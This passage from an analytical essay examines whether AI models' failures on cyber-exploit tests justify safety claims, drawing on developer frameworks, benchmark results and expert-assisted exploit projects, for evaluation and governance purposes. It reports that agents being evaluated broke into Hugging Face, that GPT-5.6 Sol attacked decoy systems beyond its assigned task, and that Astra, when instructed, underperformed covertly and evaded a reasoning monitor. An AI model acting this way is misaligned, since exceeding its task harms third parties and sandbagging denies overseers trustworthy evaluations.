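| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
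| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

Suppose a dangerous task is four times as long as the tasks the best models can complete. New models would close that gap in 16 months by the November estimate, but in little more than nine by the February estimate. An evaluator who had set a timetable in November would have had to shorten it by almost half in February.

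Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a low token limit. The trend before Mythos Preview is more certain, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. The tasks are self-contained exercises, though, and none is a full exploit chain.

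A doubling time also tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, while the rule-out argument is about whether a model can succeed at all. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits which experts said would have taken them weeks. Going from three hours to two working weeks takes almost five doublings, or about 27 months at Lyptus's recent rate, but Anthropic's two reports were 32 days apart. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a two-week horizon would require the model to succeed at half of all such tasks, and Carlini and colleagues describe particular successes. But a model can build its first full exploit chain long before its time horizon reaches the length of the work involved, so a timetable based on horizons will tend to be too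 slow.

New models aren't always better at exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, and the model remained well behind Mythos 5 at turning bugs into exploits. A developer may be able to preserve an inability this way for a time, but not dependably. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits either, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

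It is safest to test every new model before relying on a predecessor's failure. Claims about AI in general, such as "no available model can build a full exploit chain", need review even when a particular developer has released nothing new. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months.

### Changes to a model after its release

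Doubling times describe the newest models, so they don't indicate how much an existing model will improve. Some do improve, because developers update them without changing the name. AISI tested Mythos Preview twice, the second time using a newer checkpoint (saved version). The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also completed the institute's other simulated attack in six of ten. A finding of inability based on the earlier checkpoint would have been out of date before Mythos Preview had a successor. Evaluators should name the exact version they tested and repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

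People can also get more from a version that hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits autonomously in their internal tests. They also mentioned that an independent security company had used it, with human guidance, to exploit a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A test of the model working alone would miss the second result. Better tools, larger budgets and further training can have similar effects, so Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets an allowance for improvement in advance. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) can no longer control or even observe most of these changes.

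New information can also help an old model. A patch released months after a model's evaluation can reveal a bug, and a model too weak to find a zero-day may be able to exploit that bug on machines that haven't installed the patch. Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 could exploit two of the 18 Firefox bugs when it had the patches. Mythos Preview needed just under an hour for its first exploit, while the release containing the fix typically came 19 days after the fix became public. Evaluators who tested only for zero-days would miss this route, and those who tested on n-days should repeat the test with recent ones.

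Changes to the target can help the defender. After receiving several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's process sandbox by tampering with shared objects in the privileged part of the browser, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Its engineers later read the logs of AI models searching for escapes and found many attempts of this kind, all of which the new design had stopped. A model that could once have escaped that way no longer can, at least in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

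## Which safety claims do such failures support?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know how long its test results will remain accurate. They compare the results with a level of ability they consider dangerous, and that level determines which safeguards they need. Until recently, models' failures on these tests made the decision easy. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

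### How developers interpret a low score

OpenAI has two danger levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

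Neither the High nor the Critical level is defined by the ability to build a full exploit chain. One chain against one browser wouldn't count as "many" systems, and a model could reach Critical by planning attacks that never involve a browser. A model that can't build a chain may still be at High.

To judge a model's capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen in advance. A score above the threshold is a sign that the model may have reached the level, but it may only lead to more tests. If the scores stay below, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, may conclude that the model hasn't reached the level and recommend no further action. Yet the same document calls any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Relying on low scores is consistent with that only if the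 thresholds are far enough below the danger level to allow for what the tests miss.

Such a gap can close quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of CTF challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level.

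In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treated cyber tests mainly as early warnings, with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the danger level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for the first cyber level that year, but DeepMind concluded that the model was still below that level. In its safety case on scheming, however, DeepMind treated stealth and situational awareness as necessary for severe harm, so failure at these was enough to rule the harm out.

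Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, so failing a cyber test couldn't show that a Claude model was below one. The company used such tests to watch for change. In March 2026, for example, it reported that Claude wasn't yet writing full exploit chains against Firefox.

OpenAI came closest to the rule-out argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in the early summer of 2026. In announcing it, OpenAI reported that the model had found bugs and built primitives in Chromium and Firefox, but "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested". OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that, in testing, the model could not attack hardened targets from start to finish by itself.

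This is better evidence than a failed CTF challenge because the model attempted something close to the dangerous task. OpenAI also admitted that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this limitation as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

### Why OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, 29 days after the date of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI isolating its tests, monitoring all agentic uses of Astra and pausing work that didn't meet the new controls. OpenAI took these precautions because it could not rule out Critical, before it had concluded that Astra was at that level.

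OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reached that conclusion on 1 September. The benchmark results were suggestive. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench but might have remembered some of the bugs, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 recent V8 vulnerabilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 31.5 per cent on this version, somewhat below the figure in the secondary account cited earlier. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. On Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges that mostly require zero-days in software such as file parsers, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

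The strongest evidence came from two tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, builds and common research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra ran at its highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that take on parts of the work).

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into an exploit that ran code outside the process sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build being tested lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full rights within 12 hours.

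Together the two attacks cover every barrier in a full exploit chain, but OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra combined them. The company withheld the names of both products, so outsiders can't tell whether the browser and the operating system could run on the same machine, though the definition of Critical doesn't require that.

An outside test was more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found zero-days in widely used products, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. For example, it achieved code execution in a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. It also solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

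An evaluator could reasonably have argued from Irregular's results alone that Astra was below Critical, since Critical requires success against hardened systems. OpenAI's tests undermine that argument. The targets differed, and Irregular's environment had no public internet access, so the difference in results can't be traced to one cause. But Irregular tested the dangerous ability fairly directly, and even then Astra's failure didn't show that it lacked the ability.

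OpenAI's choice of Critical seems reasonable, because the model broke two very well-defended products with no expert guidance, and underrating the model would be much worse than overrating it. The choice was arguably too quick, though, since it generalised from a small number of successes. OpenAI's published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system, which is hardly "many" critical systems, and nobody outside can check the details. Irregular's findings cover more varied targets, but not fully hardened ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so the definitions may soon change.

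### Four claims, from narrow to broad

A developer might draw any of four conclusions from a model's failures, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the failures |
|---|---|
| This set-up failed these tasks | Run records that exclude broken tools, refusals and grading errors |
| The model cannot build a full exploit chain alone | Good reason to think that any chain builder could do the tasks; results with better tools, larger budgets and fine-tuning; preferably attempts at the chain itself |
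| The model gives a skilled person no material help | A comparison of experts working with and without it, at every stage of a chain |
| The model is safe to release | Evidence about other harms, the model's own conduct, the safeguards, and whether the developer can withdraw it |

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 Sol and browsers makes the narrowest claim. Concluding from it that the model cannot build a chain alone requires all three premises of the rule-out argument. The claim that the model gives no material help is stronger still, because any model that could build a chain alone would help an expert, but one without that ability might also help.

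Whether a model is safe to release depends on much more than its abilities. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits with the default safeguards, and 92 per cent with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

A model can also fail its assigned task and still do damage, so a low solve rate doesn't show that the model is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack decoy infrastructure placed near the real target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3 per cent of cases, but it attacked the decoy in 59.6 per cent and broke into it in 53.0 per cent.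 The decoys were presumably much easier to exploit than the assigned programs, so these results don't show a hidden ability to build exploit chains.

### Can a model that fails alone still help an expert?

OpenAI's definition of High for cybersecurity emphasises automation, whereas its standard for biological weapons is whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that AI might "massively boost humans" at cyberattacks before it automates them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does include lower barriers for attackers in its description of cyber risk, but a test of a model working alone can't measure how much the model lowers them.

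Three published projects show how much models can contribute when experts work with them. Pedhapati, the chief technical officer of the security company Hacktron, used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Three months later, he gave a similar task to GPT-5.6 Sol and described the work in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security firm Calif describes the third project, in which its team worked with Claude, Gemini and Codex.

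| | Hacktron, Opus 4.6 | Hacktron, GPT-5.6 Sol | Calif, several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Discord's Chrome 138, nine major versions out of date | Chrome 149, a recent version | Chrome on Windows 11 |
| Vulnerabilities | Already public or patched | Already fixed in V8's source code | Five, found by the team |
| Defences passed | V8 heap sandbox; Discord's main window had no process sandbox | V8 heap sandbox | V8 heap sandbox, then the barrier to Chrome's graphics process |
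| Human effort | About 20 hours over a week | "Limited nudges" over three days | Three part-time people, about three months |
| Money | $2,283 for model use | $1,596.89 for model use | $117,000 earned in bug rewards |

None of these was a full exploit chain. Pedhapati calls both of his exploits full chains, but neither post describes an escape from the process sandbox. The GPT-5.6 exploit ended by opening the calculator, which a normally sandboxed renderer shouldn't be able to do, so the process sandbox was presumably off. Calif's exploit ended in the graphics process, which has more rights than a renderer but is still restricted.

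The Opus 4.6 project is the most relevant to the rule-out argument. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in about 350 runs of Anthropic's Firefox test, so an evaluator had good reason to say that it couldn't build a chain alone. It also needed a lot of help from Pedhapati. Opus tried 27 approaches that failed, and he ended sessions that were making no progress. Eventually he chose the V8 bug and gave the model a publicly reported heap sandbox bypass to adapt. But he didn't operate the debugger or explain how to exploit V8, and he estimates that the work would normally take a person weeks.

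GPT-5.6 Sol needed much less help. At its highest setting, Ultra, it delegated about 70 per cent of the work to 74 subagents and completed the exploit. At the Medium setting, it could leak information from outside the heap sandbox but couldn't gain control of memory there, and Pedhapati stopped the run. Grok 4.5, another company's model, got stuck at the same point.

Calif's account divides the credit more evenly between the people and the models. The people chose what information to give the models and rejected false leads. When they left Claude to adapt the exploit from a stand-alone version of V8 to the real browser, it tried many strategies and failed, then succeeded after one short hint. Claude and Codex did most of the slow work of making the exploit reliable, and Claude solved one problem by pointing the team to a mathematical result outside their expertise. The researcher who found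 the bugs had almost no background in browsers. Calif estimates that the work would once have taken a leading firm six months to a year, working full time.

These projects have no control group. Pedhapati and Calif made their own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and people are more likely to publish successes than failures. Both firms also benefit from the publicity, and OpenAI has become a customer of Hacktron. The time savings could be smaller than they suggest, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for AI to have given no material help. The claim that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and above give no material help is no longer credible, even where they cannot build a chain alone.

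Showing that a weaker model gives no help would be difficult. Suppose 30 per cent of experts could finish an exploit in two weeks without the model and 60 per cent could with it. A standard trial would need about 42 experts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large effect. With ten in each group, it would miss the effect about three times in four. Exploit developers are scarce, so a trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. AI developers are more likely to find one stage at which the model clearly saves an expert time, which would disprove the claim, than to establish that the model gives no help.

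### Models behind the frontier

The rule-out argument is most useful for smaller and cheaper models, because a developer can compare them with a stronger model it has tested more thoroughly. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models related to Astra, which it rated High but below Critical.

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in JavaScript engines (SEC-bench Pro) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
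| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench with recent bugs | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Astra's ExploitGym score comes from the secondary account cited earlier. OpenAI reasoned that GPT-6 Sol had performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and that Luna had done worse than GPT-6 Sol. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to build a browser chain in a direct test, GPT-6 Sol and Luna would probably fail too. OpenAI made this kind of inference explicitly in biology, where it didn't run separate Critical tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

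It is better to compare a model's results on easier tests with those of a stronger model that failed to build a full exploit chain than with an arbitrary score, because this links the easier tests to the dangerous task. But the weaker model's classification then depends on the stronger model's test being right. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have built a chain with more time or better tools, the conclusion about GPT-6 Sol loses much of its support. The weaker model must also be weaker at each stage of the chain, since a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one kind of exploitation.

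For Luna, the argument is fairly strong. It exploited none of 20 recent V8 bugs. If those bugs are a fair sample, this implies with 95 per cent confidence that it can exploit at most about 14 per cent of similar bugs under the same conditions. A full chain also requires finding a bug, escaping the process sandbox and reaching the kernel. Luna may still be a useful assistant, because it turns a supplied bug into a working exploit in more than a tenth of ExploitGym tasks.

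Claiming that a model cannot build full exploit chains takes a much stronger argument if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model if the claim proves wrong, but it can do neither after publishing the weights. Users can also remove the model's refusals and train it on worked exploits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the weights will be released, and treats such a release as a reason to reassess a model.

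An open-weight model can become dangerous even if it trails the frontier. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models trail by six months, the best closed models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. That margin is small when attackers can keep improving an open-weight model for years.

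A weak model also has easier targets than those in most tests. Pedhapati checked the desktop programs on his own computer when Chrome 147 was current, and found that Slack contained Chrome 132 and Notion contained Chrome 144. According to Hacktron, every program he listed still had unpatched, publicly known process-sandbox escapes. An attacker could try to build a chain entirely from n-days, so an open-weight model's inability to discover zero-days would offer little protection.

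### Conditions for a defensible rule-out

A rule-out argument can still be sound for some models. It should meet five conditions:

1. The task is one that any chain builder could do.
2. The testers have measured how much better tools, budgets and training improve the result.
3. They state the highest success rate that is consistent with the failures.
4. The model's best result is well short of the dangerous ability.
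5. The finding has an expiry date.

Labelling a task "easy" doesn't make it a prerequisite for harder ones. Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy ones, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Astra also did better on hard challenges (39 per cent) than on medium ones (30 per cent). Small samples may explain part of this, but failing at "medium" tasks doesn't rule out success at "hard" ones. Failure at the same task with obstacles removed is a safer basis for inferring that a model can't build a full exploit chain.

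To allow for elicitation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the model's highest success rate with any harness. Refusals need separate treatment. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the threshold of 80 per cent, but its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Its true ability lies between those figures, so only the higher one could safely support a claim that the model lacks the capability. Cyber evaluators can also count refusals as successes, or they can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

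Deliberate underperformance is becoming harder to rule out. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but a low score from a future model with this skill will be weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older one. In its framework, OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes underperformance or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true score.

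The bound should apply to bugs as well as attempts, as the 14 per cent bound for Luna does, and to the dangerous task itself where possible. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because, as Irregular points out, each challenge GPT-5.6 Sol solved was a successful attack on a widely used system.

A safety margin has to be based on a test that separates dangerous models from safer ones. SEC-bench Pro wouldn't work well because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which are on opposite sides of the Critical threshold, scored 79.1 and 85.4 per cent on it. Sandbox Bench clearly separates Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but those three get the same score, so it can't show which of them is closest to the threshold. The ExploitBench version with recent bugs is more useful because it separates all three GPT-6 models.

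The expiry date should depend on how quickly conditions are changing. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model in February 2026 to its first Critical one in September, so a finding about a developer's future models would have been dangerous to rely on after a few months. For a single model kept on the developer's servers, six months might be reasonable, with an earlier retest if the model, its tools or its access changes. For open weights, the date serves only as a warning to defenders, because the developer can't act when it arrives. The margin must therefore last as long as people are likely to use the model.

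### A cheap filter or a direct test?

Easier tasks are a sensible way to decide which models need expensive tests. Suppose a company has 100 models or variants to check, five of which can build a full exploit chain. An easy test costs $500 per model, and a direct test costs $20,000. The easy test wrongly clears 5 per cent of the chain builders and correctly clears 80 per cent of the others. Testing every model directly would cost $2 million. Giving every model the easy test, then directly testing only those it doesn't clear, would cost about $525,000 and miss an average of 0.25 chain builders. That risk may be acceptable for models with restricted access, but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

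These figures are invented, but they show that the filter is worth using when there are many models and most are weak. A developer with one new frontier model saves at most one direct test, and the model will probably pass the filter. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF challenges because models were scoring too close to full marks for the results to be informative.

A direct test also removes the doubt about whether the easier task was necessary. In the notation used earlier, v becomes zero but e remains, because the model may still fail for lack of time, tools or effort. Such tests no longer take prohibitively long. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours, including adapting it to the official release, and Pedhapati's renderer exploit cost less than $1,600 in model use. Testers also need experts to supervise and to confirm that the target has its normal defences. OpenAI's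 experts discovered the need for this check only after Astra's first success.

The main objection to direct tests is that success produces a working exploit. Evaluators can limit this danger by isolating the test, keeping the exploit secret and reporting the flaws promptly, as OpenAI says it did. Easier tests can be dangerous too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking one. For a frontier model that already does well on tests that supply the bugs, a carefully isolated direct test before release is probably worth the added risk. For a model like Luna, the easier tests may be enough if the developer controls access and claims only that the model can't build a full exploit chain alone.
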